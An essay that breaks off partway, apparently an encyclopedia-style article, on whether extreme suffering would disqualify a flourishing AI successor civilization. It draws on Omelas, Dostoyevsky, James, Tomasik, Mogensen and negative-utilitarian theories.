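# Whether extreme suffering disqualifies an otherwise flourishing AI successor civilization

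## What it would mean for suffering to disqualify an AI successor

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds will, or should, take over from humanity as the main inhabitants of the future. Critics and journalists call its supporters successionists. These supporters disagree about why the change would be good and whether any humans would remain afterwards, but many of them picture a successor civilization, a society of AI or posthuman minds whose members live far better than people do now. Such a society could be so large that even a tiny share of terrible lives would amount to many individuals. Would extreme suffering, meaning suffering as bad as prolonged torture, make a successor civilization unacceptable however well everyone else in it lived, and does it matter how much of it there is?

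The moral problem is older than the interest in AI. Its best-known form is Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The question about AI successors assumes that AI systems can suffer. This is unsettled, though scientists increasingly take the possibility seriously, according to the critical review *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*.

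### Arguments for succession and an argument against

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella runs symposia called "Worthy Successor" and an interview series of the same name on his podcast, *The Trajectory*. He thinks advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life", as a magazine article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society puts it. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is, for now, the torch that carries its flame.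 He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further, with kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine. Some of the audience hoped to merge with machines. A researcher from a large AI company was content for humans to die out, reasoning that AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. He gave four steps in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He allows that the result could be good or bad, and wants any change to be voluntary. His tone is still welcoming, and in the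 abstract for his talk *The future of AI* he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". None of the four steps concerns how the successors' lives would go for them.

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues from welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. He assumes that people will be able to build minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, and that they can fairly easily leave out human failings such as aging, callousness and cruelty. He then argues that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those generations are. If the land, energy and materials that keep a human alive could support an artificial creature with a much better life, we should create the artificial creature instead.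 Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction without force or suicide, which it could do by making each generation smaller than the one before.

*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, attacks reasoning of this kind. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post recommending the essay, attributes it to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The essay's target is total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, meaning all pleasure minus all suffering, counted equally for sentient beings of every species. If AIs could get more pleasure out of each watt than humans do, and could exist in far larger numbers, the sum would be greatest when the resources went to them. The essay likens such AIs to the "utility monster" of an older thought experiment, a being so efficient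 at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians ought to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have proposed the friendlier name "super-beneficiary". Hendrycks finds it revealing that they also describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

The essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better for the exchange. He estimates that another 5% or so accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The essay doesn't explain how he reached these figures. Much of its other evidence is biographical (marriages, a shared house, a common background in the effective altruism movement), which is better evidence that people know each other than that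 they hold these views. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people named would endorse extinction, but fears that they would accept a risk of it for the sake of a happier universe.

The AIs in this essay are uniformly happy, in a state of "unmitigated bliss". Suffering appears in the definition of utilitarianism, as the quantity to subtract, but plays almost no part afterwards. Hendrycks objects that the humans would be gone, and this objection would be just as strong if no AI ever suffered. So the essay leaves open what a successionist should say about a civilization that is blissful almost everywhere but includes some suffering.

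### The conditions people set

People who are open to succession usually still set conditions on the successor. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is undecided whether the future should be human, lists several in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The successors should be conscious and should be distinct individuals rather than a hive mind. They should have art, science, philosophy and curiosity that go beyond the physics a machine needs to pursue a fixed goal. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace humans by force. The list does not mention suffering. Because the successors would be conscious individuals, they could be tortured, and a society could meet every condition on the list while torturing some of its members.

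Other writers use different criteria for a successor. The cosmologist Martin Rees, in Faggella's podcast episode *Martin Rees*, makes consciousness the condition for humanity to step aside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, describes the successor as a whole civilization guided toward greater wisdom, with AI as a set of tools for getting there. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider a successor that could preserve and pass on what is valuable in humanity if a catastrophe threatened to wipe humans out. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would give AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and wants them to revise their values as they reflect.

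Requiring a successor civilization to be wise or morally reflective makes a separate condition about suffering unnecessary only if such a civilization would not torture anybody. Predicting that it would not takes a side in the dispute. If enough happiness can make up for torture, a wise civilization might let the torture of a small number of minds continue because preventing it would sacrifice a great deal of happiness elsewhere. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a forum post, distinguishes between an AI being desirable because its preferences fit human values and an AI mattering morally because it can suffer. Conditions about wisdom and alignment concern the preferences of the AIs in charge and do not settle what happens to the AIs that suffer.

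The closest thing to an explicit condition about suffering concerns human suffering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humanity could lose its ability to set its own goals, notes that some successionists are "explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction", citing Faggella as an example. The torment of artificial minds is a separate and potentially much larger problem.

In this literature, suffering is more often a reason to replace the present inhabitants. *Eigenism* (2026), which sets out the ethical theory that Hendrycks recommends in place of utilitarianism, reconstructs the utilitarian case for succession as the argument that a human life is expensive, fragile and prone to suffering, and that the same resources could support many more contented digital minds. Lavazza and Vilaça mention scholars who see human extinction as a possible solution to the suffering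 that humans cause. Shiller adds in a footnote that replacing all animal life on Earth, too, would end the immense suffering in nature. If suffering is a reason to replace humans and animals, it ought to count against a successor as well, though it is harder to say how heavily.

Shiller does address that briefly while defending the principle about future generations. Nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects in the far future. Shiller argues that if we had reasons against causing harm but no corresponding reasons to provide benefits, we might have to reject policies that lead to a good situation overall but include some significant harms. Shiller finds this unwelcome and infers that good consequences must be able to balance bad ones. That is hard to deny for most harms. People build roads, for example, even though some people will die on them. But someone who thinks torture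 is different can accept this about roads and still deny that benefits can balance torture, and Shiller's remark gives them no reason to change their mind.

### The example civilization

Suppose a successor civilization has 10^16 members, more than a million times the number of people alive today. All of them have very good lives except 10,000, about the population of a small town. Those 10,000 have tortured lives, meaning lives so dominated by extreme suffering that, on the view under dispute, no happiness elsewhere could make up for them. That is one tortured life in a trillion. At the same rate, Earth would need more than a hundred times its present population to be expected to contain even one.

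Philosophers call a life worth living if it is good on balance for the one who lives it. All but 10,000 members of the example civilization have lives well worth living. Judging how good the civilization is as a whole requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Most axiologies aggregate, which means they combine the benefits and harms of many individuals into one overall assessment. The simplest way to aggregate is the total view, which measures how good an outcome is by adding up the welfare in it.

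On the total view the example is a matter of arithmetic. Count each very good life as +1 and each tortured life as −*d*, where *d* says how many very good lives it takes to balance one tortured life. An empty universe scores zero. The civilization scores

10^16 − 10^4 − (10^4 × *d*)

which is positive as long as *d* is below about 10^12. So for the civilization to come out worse than nothing, a tortured life would have to be roughly a trillion times as bad as a very good life is good. Suppose *d* is a million, which already sounds like a lot. The tortured lives then cost the civilization about one millionth of its total.

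In this calculation the good lives outweigh the tortured ones, meaning that the outcome is better overall with both than with neither. But the 10,000 are not compensated, because they get nothing from the happiness of the others, whereas a patient who goes through a painful operation gets the healthy years that follow. For that reason, some philosophers doubt that welfare can be added up across individuals in this way at all.

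Others accept adding up in general but deny that it works for torture, often by appealing to lexical priority. One value has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which put "azure" before "baa" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow. If avoiding tortured lives has lexical priority over creating happy ones, we compare the number of tortured lives first. The example civilization has 10,000 and an empty universe has none, so the empty universe is better. Adding another 10^16 happy members, or 10^100, would not change this ranking, so the formula has no finite *d*.

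### Three things "disqualify" could mean

Hardly anyone denies that the tortured lives make the civilization worse than the same civilization without them. The total view registers that too, as a cost. "Disqualify" suggests something stronger, and at least three claims could fit the word:

- the civilization is worse than an empty universe;
- it is worse than the alternatives that are actually available;
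- it would be wrong to bring it about.

Calling the civilization worse than an empty universe means that its good lives do not outweigh its tortured ones. Whether that is true depends only on what the civilization contains. On the total view, the claim is false unless *d* is above a trillion. Under lexical priority, it is true, and would still be true if there were one tortured life instead of 10,000.

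Whether the civilization is worse than the alternatives also depends on what the alternatives are. If its founders could have had the same 10^16 minus 10,000 good lives without the tortured ones, nearly every theory ranks that option higher, even if the civilization is far better than nothing. But the civilization can be better than a continuing human future. Human history has almost certainly contained more than 10,000 tortured lives, through slavery, war and untreated disease. If the human future would also contain more than 10,000, someone who cares above all about avoiding such lives should prefer the successor, while still thinking it worse than an empty universe. And if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, a lasting human future is not an option. The choice would then be between better and worse successors, and extreme suffering could still be the reason to choose one over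 another.

Successionists mostly need to show that an AI successor would be better than a human future. Shiller argues that artificial creatures would have better lives than the humans they replaced, and Faggella asks whether people would prefer the successor to humanity. Both positions require more than a successor that is better than an empty universe, which would be a low standard for a future that people are supposed to welcome.

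The claim that it would be wrong to bring the civilization about is a claim about right action, meaning what people may or must do, and it does not follow automatically from a ranking of outcomes. Shiller separates the two, holding that replacing humanity would be "the good and decent thing" but that people who declined to do it might do nothing wrong, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the choice to them. Similarly, Alexander thinks that if conscious and cultured aliens came to kill humanity and take the Earth, humans would be entitled to fight back, because the aliens' being more advanced would not override humans' right to life. A critic of the example civilization could argue that, even if it were the best available outcome, its founders would wrong the 10,000 minds whose lives are torture by knowingly creating them as part of a plan that benefits others. Founders who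 had taken every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the torture would be in a different position, although the outcome would be just as bad.

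## The Omelas story and the objection drawn from it

People who object that founders would wrong the 10,000 minds they knowingly create for torture usually cite Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", which was published in 1973 and won a Hugo Award the following year. Teachers have used it ever since to start arguments about whether the happiness of many can justify the misery of one.

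### The story and its terms

The story has hardly any plot. On the first day of summer, the people of Omelas, a city by the sea, hold a festival with music, processions and a horse race. They have no king, soldiers, priests or slaves. They are intelligent and cultured, and the narrator lets readers fill in most other details as they like. Then, suspecting that readers still don't believe in such a place, the narrator describes one more thing.

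A child lives in a locked, windowless room in a cellar under the city. It is nearly ten but looks about six. It gets half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and is so thin that its legs have no calves. It sits naked in its own excrement, with sores all over its buttocks and thighs. It used to scream for help at night, but now it mostly whines. Sometimes it promises to be good if somebody will let it out.

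Everything the citizens value depends on the child's misery, including their friendships, their children's health, their scholars' wisdom, the harvest and even the weather. If anyone brought the child up into the sunlight and washed and fed it, the prosperity and delight of Omelas would end that day. Nobody may even say a kind word to the child. Le Guin never explains how the bargain works or who made it.

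Children in Omelas learn about the suffering child from adults when they are between eight and twelve, and many of the young go to see it. They come home in tears or in a rage, and may brood for years. Most eventually accept the child's suffering, reasoning that freedom would do it little good by now and that releasing it would throw away the happiness of thousands for the chance of happiness for one. A few people, young and old, leave the city instead, but nobody frees the child. Those who leave go alone and do not come back. The narrator cannot describe where they are going and says the place may not exist.

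### Ivan Karamazov's ticket and James's lost soul

The idea is about a century older than the story. In Dostoyevsky's 1880 novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan Karamazov raises it in an argument with his brother Alyosha, a novice monk. Ivan collects accounts of cruelty to children. In one, parents shut their five-year-old daughter in a freezing outhouse all night, where she weeps and prays to "dear, kind God". In another, a general sets his hounds on an eight-year-old boy in front of his mother because the boy had hurt a dog's paw with a stone. Ivan is willing to believe that an eternal harmony will one day make sense of all this, and that he might even join in the praise. But he refuses that harmony in advance and "most respectfully" returns his ticket to it.

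Ivan then asks Alyosha two questions. The first is whether Alyosha would agree to design a human destiny that gave everyone happiness and peace at last, if he had to torture one small creature to death to do it. Alyosha says he would not. The second is whether he can accept the idea that the people he was building it for would agree to be happy on those terms. Alyosha says he cannot.

Ivan combines several objections that philosophers have since separated. He thinks the harmony is not worth the child's tears, which is a claim about value. He asks why innocent children should have to suffer for it, which is a question of justice. He protests that they become material to "enrich the soil" for a future harmony, which is a complaint about using people. He also denies that the boy's mother may forgive the general for what her son suffered, though she may forgive him for her own grief. Finally,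 he says he would stick to his refusal "even if I were wrong", which suggests he is not only claiming that the harm outweighs the good.

Le Guin said that she had forgotten Dostoyevsky's version and had taken the idea from the American philosopher William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address published in 1891, James imagines a world that outdoes every utopia of his day, where millions are permanently happy on the condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" leads a life of lonely torture. James thinks we might feel an impulse to clutch at this happiness, but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting the bargain.

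James uses the case to make the psychological point that some moral feelings do not come from associating things with pleasure and pain. He finds the bargain hideous, but he never concludes that no amount of happiness could make up for the lost soul's torture. Later in the same essay he writes that "there are no absolute evils" and that the one unconditional commandment is to bring about the largest total universe of good we can see. He does not explain how this fits with his reaction to the bargain. *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, a study of the essay, calls its outlook consequentialist, meaning roughly that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes. James is therefore a poor authority for the view that torture disqualifies a utopia.

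### Tomasik's argument about space

Brian Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, turns the story against the hope of filling the reachable universe with blissful posthuman minds. He quotes Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a posthuman describes a life of unbroken joy and begs the present generation to help bring it about. Set out in steps, Tomasik's argument goes like this:

1. Omelas should not exist. The happiness of the city does not justify the misery of the child.
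2. If that is so, the happiness of a posthuman civilization does not justify the extreme suffering in it either, unless the two cases differ in some way that matters.
3. Expansion into space can be expected to produce far more extreme suffering than one child's, and more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas has.
4. The differences between the cases do not excuse expansion.
5. So anyone who rejects Omelas should doubt that humanity ought to expand into space.

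Tomasik supports the third step by arguing that more computing power means more ability to create suffering on an astronomical scale, and that precautions could never make the probability of terrible outcomes low enough. He gives no estimate of that probability. He also warns people who would accept Omelas that it is much better than almost any future they could realistically expect, so they too should be careful about what they are working toward.

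The third step combines a claim about the amount of suffering with a claim about its ratio to happiness, and the example civilization is worse than Omelas on the first measure but better on the second. Le Guin mentions "thousands" of citizens. If Omelas has 10,000, one in 10,000 inhabitants is a victim, compared with one in a trillion in the example civilization. That ratio is 100 million times better, yet the example civilization has 10,000 times as many victims. Somebody who accepts Omelas because thousands of splendid lives outweigh one terrible one has no reason to reject the example civilization, and Tomasik's warning does not apply to it. Somebody who rejects Omelas because nothing could make up for the child's misery should also reject the example civilization, even though its future has gone far better than Tomasik expects.

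### How far the analogy holds

In Omelas, the child's misery is certain, the city's happiness requires it, and every adult citizen knows about it. In a successor civilization, extreme suffering might instead be a risk, a by-product, or something preventable.

Tomasik considers the objection that a posthuman civilization could in principle eliminate all the suffering within its reach, and that if it failed, the failure would be an accident. He replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without the child's misery. Similarly, people who expand into space can't have theirs without some probability of massive suffering.

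Whether this is a good reply depends on the kind of risk. Suppose that each of the 10^16 members of the example civilization independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a tortured life. The expected number of tortured lives is then 10,000, and the actual number would almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. The probability that there are none is *e*^−10,000, or about one in 10^4343. Founders who knew these figures could hardly claim that the suffering was only a possibility, because they would know roughly how many members would have tortured lives, though not which ones.

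But the risk could concern the civilization as a whole. There might be a 1% chance that a sadistic ruler takes over and tortures minds on an enormous scale, and a 99% chance that nobody is ever tortured. The founders would then be taking a gamble they would probably win, whereas the suffering in Omelas is certain. A person could reject Omelas and still think some gambles of this sort are worth taking, even if a 1% chance of mass torture is far too high.

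Tomasik's reply is weaker against the point about necessity. He is right that the citizens and the founders both face suffering they do not want. But in Omelas the misery produces the happiness, so rescuing the victim would end that happiness. The good lives in a successor civilization need not depend on the tortured ones. Even if a few tortured lives are bound to occur, the civilization could free each victim it finds without giving up much. Tomasik's comparison therefore applies only to the suffering that would remain after all reasonable efforts at prevention and rescue, and the amount is an empirical question that can't be settled from the story. A civilization that could easily rescue its victims and didn't would be worse than Omelas in one respect, because it could not claim that rescuing them would destroy everyone else's happiness.

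Whether the citizens know about the torture matters mostly for blame. Inhabitants of a civilization spread across many stars might not know that anyone was being tortured, and innocent ignorance would excuse them, but founders who had foreseen the torture would still be to blame.

### Why people reject Omelas

Tomasik thinks that rejecting Omelas has important implications for space colonization, whatever one's reason for rejecting it. That conclusion is hasty, because what else one should reject depends on that reason.

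One possible reason is unfairness, since a single child does all the suffering and everyone else enjoys the benefits. As Tomasik describes this reading, it would be fair if everybody had to suffer a little for their own greater joy. If the citizens took turns, each spending one day of childhood in the cellar, most people would probably find the arrangement much easier to accept. But taking turns removes the years of unbroken misery along with the unfairness, so we can't tell which of them people minded. A lottery is a better test because it removes only the unfairness. If the city chose the child by lot at birth, every citizen would have run the same small risk for the same large chance of a wonderful life, and the child in the cellar would suffer exactly as before. Somebody who no longer objects was objecting to unfairness, but anyone who still objects has at least one other reason.

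Unfairness can't be the only thing wrong with the child's situation, because a city where everyone lived in a cellar would be fair and far worse. Tomasik leans toward negative utilitarianism, the family of views that put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and gives fairness no weight of its own. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that people should not confuse intuitions about fairness with intuitions about suffering.

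Tomasik is more interested in the reading on which nothing could outweigh the child's misery, but when he read the story in 2006, he decided that horror at the arrangement was a failure to appreciate how much joy there was elsewhere in the city. *The Compensation Question*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, includes Omelas and Ivan's refusal in a series of cases meant to make readers doubt whether anything can compensate for extreme suffering. The general position is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU), the view that some lives are so bad that adding even one such life could not be made up for by any number of good ones.

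LTNU's own sympathizers have noticed a weakness in the story as evidence for LTNU. The Center's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* calls the child's suffering horrific but exceedingly mild compared with how bad suffering can get. A defender of LTNU could set the threshold well above the child's suffering, accept Omelas, and still reject a city that depended on something worse. People's willingness to live in Omelas would then not count against LTNU, but their recoil from it would also be weaker evidence for LTNU. If people would recoil just as strongly from a city that had to keep one child lonely and frightened but otherwise healthy, a threshold at the level of torture would not explain their reaction. The lifelong torture in James's example and the child tortured to death in Ivan's are closer to the suffering that LTNU is about.

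### Using the child, and living off its misery

In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) doubts that people's reaction to the story is about value. He thinks readers sympathize with those who walk away because what the city does to the child is wrong, and an act can be wrong without making the world worse overall. In a familiar example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do this, but few conclude that it is no better for five people to survive than for one.

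Mogensen mentions two principles that could apply. One is a restriction on using an innocent person as a means to benefit oneself and others. The city clearly violates it by deliberately keeping a child hungry to secure its harvests. The other principle concerns complicity, and applies to citizens who did not imprison the child themselves but benefit from its suffering. They have agent-relative reasons to have no part in the wrong, which are reasons that concern what a particular person does or takes part in, rather than reasons to reduce the total amount of wrongdoing in the world.

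This makes better sense of the ending than LTNU does. Those who walk away do nothing for the child and, as Mogensen points out, it isn't apparent what good they achieve. Their choice is therefore easier to explain as a refusal to go on benefiting from what the city does than as an attempt to make the world better. The older versions fit the same pattern. Ivan returns his ticket, which spares no child any suffering. His second question is about the people who would accept happiness that depends on a child's suffering, and it would apply equally to a thousand of them or a trillion. James finds it hideous to enjoy the happiness after deliberately accepting the bargain.

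A defender can add that nobody could justify the arrangement to the child. Tomasik quotes the theologian John Hick making a similar point about a God who finds human history good on balance. Hick writes that the starving, the oppressed and the victims of Auschwitz can hardly be expected to share that point of view. His complaint is compatible with a positive balance, because his point is that the good outweighing their suffering goes to other people.

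An obvious objection to leaving Omelas is that it ends the leavers' complicity but keeps the child in the cellar. N. K. Jemisin, whose story "The Ones Who Stay and Fight" responds to Le Guin's, thinks people misread Le Guin if they take her to recommend leaving, and that the point is to fix the society one has. Someone who takes complicity seriously can agree, because a reason to have no part in a wrong does not cancel the reason to stop it, which may well be stronger. The citizens of Omelas could stop the wrong, but doing so would end everyone else's happiness. Those who leave are unwilling either to do that or to go on benefiting.

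It also matters whether the restriction on using people is absolute. Mogensen suggests that the response to Le Guin's story may reflect sympathy for an absolute restriction. Many philosophers who believe in such restrictions think a vastly greater good can override them, so the surgeon may not kill one person to save five but perhaps could to save a million. The example civilization has a trillion good lives for every tortured one. If its founders planned to use the 10,000 victims, an absolute restriction would forbid them to build it, while a milder one might allow it, depending on how much good and harm would result.

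### A child whom nobody uses

We can test whether the reaction comes from the child's suffering or from the city's use of her by removing the use and keeping the suffering. Mogensen imagines that she lives in a far-off country and contributes nothing to the happiness of Omelas, and that her only connection to the city is that the work of rescuing her would destroy it. In this case, he no longer has the intuition that the beauty and delight of Omelas are too little to justify letting her suffering go on.

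The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reached the opposite verdict in 1996. Mogensen reports that Mayerfeld's judgement about this sort of case stays the same even when the victim's suffering is not a means to anyone's benefit. If he is right, neither the ban on using people nor the worry about complicity fully explains the objection. According to a note in Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Mayerfeld argues more broadly in the same pages that people tend to put suffering before happiness, and not only because suffering is easier to reduce.

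Two philosophers' reports of their own intuitions can't settle this, and they may not conflict. Mayerfeld was discussing James's lost soul, who is tortured for life, while Mogensen was discussing Le Guin's child, who is starved, neglected and alone. If there is a threshold between the two cases, each philosopher could be right about his own.

Mogensen's variation also changes several things at once. Distance probably doesn't make the difference, since James also put his victim far away and still found the bargain hideous. But the citizens of the new Omelas allow the suffering rather than impose it as the old ones did, and ending it now requires destroying a city. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects to this last feature because people can think it very bad to destroy a city, given the deaths or the violated rights, without thinking that happy lives outweigh a wretched one. The Center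 also suspects that the example appeals to status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. It would rather ask whether, starting from a world where nobody exists, it would be better to create the happy lives and the miserable one together.

*The Compensation Question* includes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that avoids some of these problems. A technician is trapped and in agony in a transmitter room during a World Cup broadcast, and nobody can help him without interrupting the match for millions of viewers. The viewers don't benefit from his pain, so nobody is using him, and rescuing him would only deprive them of some excitement. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait, however many people are watching. If he is right, the wrong of using people cannot explain every judgement of this kind.

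The technician's case doesn't show that nothing could outweigh his agony. Each viewer would lose something far less important than what he is suffering, and perhaps many small losses do not add up to a large one. This explanation applies less well to Omelas or the example civilization, where each happy member may have a whole splendid life at stake.

The Center's empty starting point suits the question about successors better than Mogensen's variation does, because the founders are deciding about minds that do not exist yet. Turning the project down would not destroy a city full of them. The founders must decide whether to create 10^16 happy minds, knowing that about 10,000 others will be tortured although nobody wants it. Neither Le Guin's story nor its variations present exactly this choice.

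### Two ways to be a victim of a successor

The 10,000 could come to be tortured for very different reasons. The civilization might torture them deliberately, because studying their responses lets it protect everyone else from a dangerous disorder. Or a rare fault in the machinery that runs all the minds might trap 10,000 of them in torment, which the founders foresaw but could not prevent. The number of victims and the intensity of their suffering are the same in both cases.

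| Why one rejects Omelas | Researchers use the 10,000 | The 10,000 suffer from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Objectionable, since some pay for the safety of the rest | Less objectionable if every member ran the same risk |
| Nothing outweighs such suffering | Worse than no civilization | Worse than no civilization, to the same degree |
| Use and complicity | Wrong to build, at least if the restriction is absolute | No one is used; the founders must still justify the risk |

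Even in the case of the fault, founders who cared only about use and complicity would owe the victims the precautions that road builders owe to drivers, and rescue wherever possible. But they could go ahead with a clear conscience when, on LTNU, the result would be worse than an empty universe.

Tomasik thinks this excuses them too easily. If you would not cause somebody severe suffering to bring new happy people into existence, he asks, why would you create the conditions for natural and social forces to cause it instead? In 2011, people in South Korea buried 1.4 million pigs alive. Tomasik asks whether you would bury the pigs yourself to create new individuals with happy lives. He argues that spending resources on creating happy beings, when you could have prevented such suffering, is the same decision in terms of outcomes.

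In terms of outcomes it may be, but the example gets much of its force from making the reader do the burying. People who think that using or harming others is a special kind of wrong will say that this is what makes it repellent. They can refuse to bury the pigs without committing themselves to much about suffering they would merely fail to prevent. But they still owe Tomasik an explanation of why foreseen torture should matter less when it comes from faulty machinery that they chose to build. It isn't enough to say that they didn't want it to happen, since nobody in Omelas wants the child to suffer either.

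The founders also differ from Le Guin's citizens, who inherited their bargain. They are closer to Ivan's architect, who can spare the child by refusing, provided nobody else takes the job. Both LTNU and the ban on using people would then support refusal in the case of the researchers. If Sutton is right that somebody will build a successor anyway, refusing is more like walking away from Omelas, which doesn't help the child.

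Suppose an engineer knows that a company will build the civilization with the 10,000 research victims whether or not she joins, and that by joining she could halve their number. On LTNU, 5,000 fewer tortured lives is an overwhelming reason to take the job. If she objects instead to taking part in the use of those minds, she has a reason to decline, and she must decide whether staying out justifies 5,000 more tortured lives.

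## The view that some suffering can never be outweighed

An engineer who joins the project to spare 5,000 minds is comparing outcomes by the number of tortured lives in each. She is acting on LTNU, which belongs to a family of views. The simpler views in that family have consequences that even people worried about suffering find hard to accept.

### From Popper's footnote to a named theory

The usual starting point is a footnote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), by the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also objected to the utilitarian formula "Maximize pleasure" because it treats pain as negative pleasure on one continuous scale. He wrote that, from the moral point of view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one person's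 pain by another's pleasure. He granted in the same footnote that rational argument cannot completely decide the matter (the site Quotewise reproduces the full text).

Taken literally, Popper's sentence covers every pain, however slight, and applies even when the same person feels both the pain and the pleasure. Most later defenders of the view have given up at least one of those claims.

R. N. Smart named the position in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) and raised an objection that is still made against it, that a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to do so. Smart admitted that this did not quite refute Popper, who had proposed two other principles, against intolerance and tyranny, alongside the one about suffering. His brother J. J. C. Smart later argued in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charitable readers should not treat Popper as a negative utilitarian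 at all.

The idea of a threshold predates the name. Knutsson (2019) reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had a theory on which some evils cannot be counterbalanced by goods, and that in 1955 he himself raised against it the objection about ending all life. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, a book that Edmund Gurney published in 1887 contains a similar view.

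### Ord's four versions

Most people now use the classification from Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), an essay he wrote to talk his friends out of the view. It sorts versions of negative utilitarianism by how much happiness counts. These versions imply different verdicts on a paradise of 10^16 very good lives whose only suffering is one pinprick, and on the example civilization with its 10,000 tortured lives.

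| Version | What happiness can do | Paradise with one pinprick | Example civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing | Worse than an empty universe | Worse than an empty universe |
| Lexical | Break ties between outcomes with equal suffering | Worse than an empty universe | Worse than an empty universe |
| Lexical threshold | Outweigh suffering below the threshold | Better than an empty universe | Worse than an empty universe |
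| Weak | Outweigh any suffering, at a high price | Better than an empty universe | Worse only if a tortured life cancels more than about a trillion good ones |

Ord rejects all four and says that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) disputes this and lists academics who have endorsed the view or something close to it. For example, J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Joseph Mendola proposed that we should improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world. Ord seems to have been wrong about the history, but a short list of supporters is only weak evidence for the view.

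He objects to the absolute version because it gives happiness no weight. The inhabitants of a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, could be about to lose nearly all of that happiness and be left with the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent the change if nobody would suffer from it.

Letting happiness break ties solves that problem only if the utopia contains no pain. Ord supposes that one inhabitant pricks her thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. The lexical version still ranks a life of muzak and potatoes for everyone above this utopia because it avoids the prick, even though everyone would be worse off, including the woman who pricked her thumb.

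In its critique, the Center again suspects status quo bias. It argues that if we were choosing which of two worlds to create, a world of untroubled people might not seem worse than a blissful one with a pain in it. It adds that the victim of a painful moment is the experience in that moment, which a later pleasant moment does not obviously compensate. It is fair to compare the worlds as if we were choosing which to create. But if each moment is a separate victim, it is hard to explain why anyone should sit through a dull hour for the sake of a wonderful evening, and most people are surer that this can be worthwhile than they are of any theory about moments.

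The weak version avoids the rose thorn problem because enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick. Ord objects that "suffering counts more than happiness" has no clear meaning until we specify a unit for measuring both. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, and the view is the same as classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. If the unit is how much an experience affects a person's own wellbeing, the view condemns some trades that benefit everyone involved. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to get 10 units of happiness. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness must say this trade makes things worse, although each person gains.

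The same ambiguity affects *d*, the number of very good lives needed to balance one tortured life. A classical utilitarian can say that a tortured life is a trillion times as bad as a very good life is good. A weak negative utilitarian can say that it is only a thousand times as bad, but that its badness should get a billion times the weight. Both set *d* at a trillion, so they would rank every civilization the same way.

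### Why pinpricks lead to torture

A threshold also avoids a problem with adding all pains into one sum, which is that enough tiny pains add up to torture. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, uses this problem to construct a counterexample. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else gets a century of neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who minimizes total pain must choose the outcome with torture.

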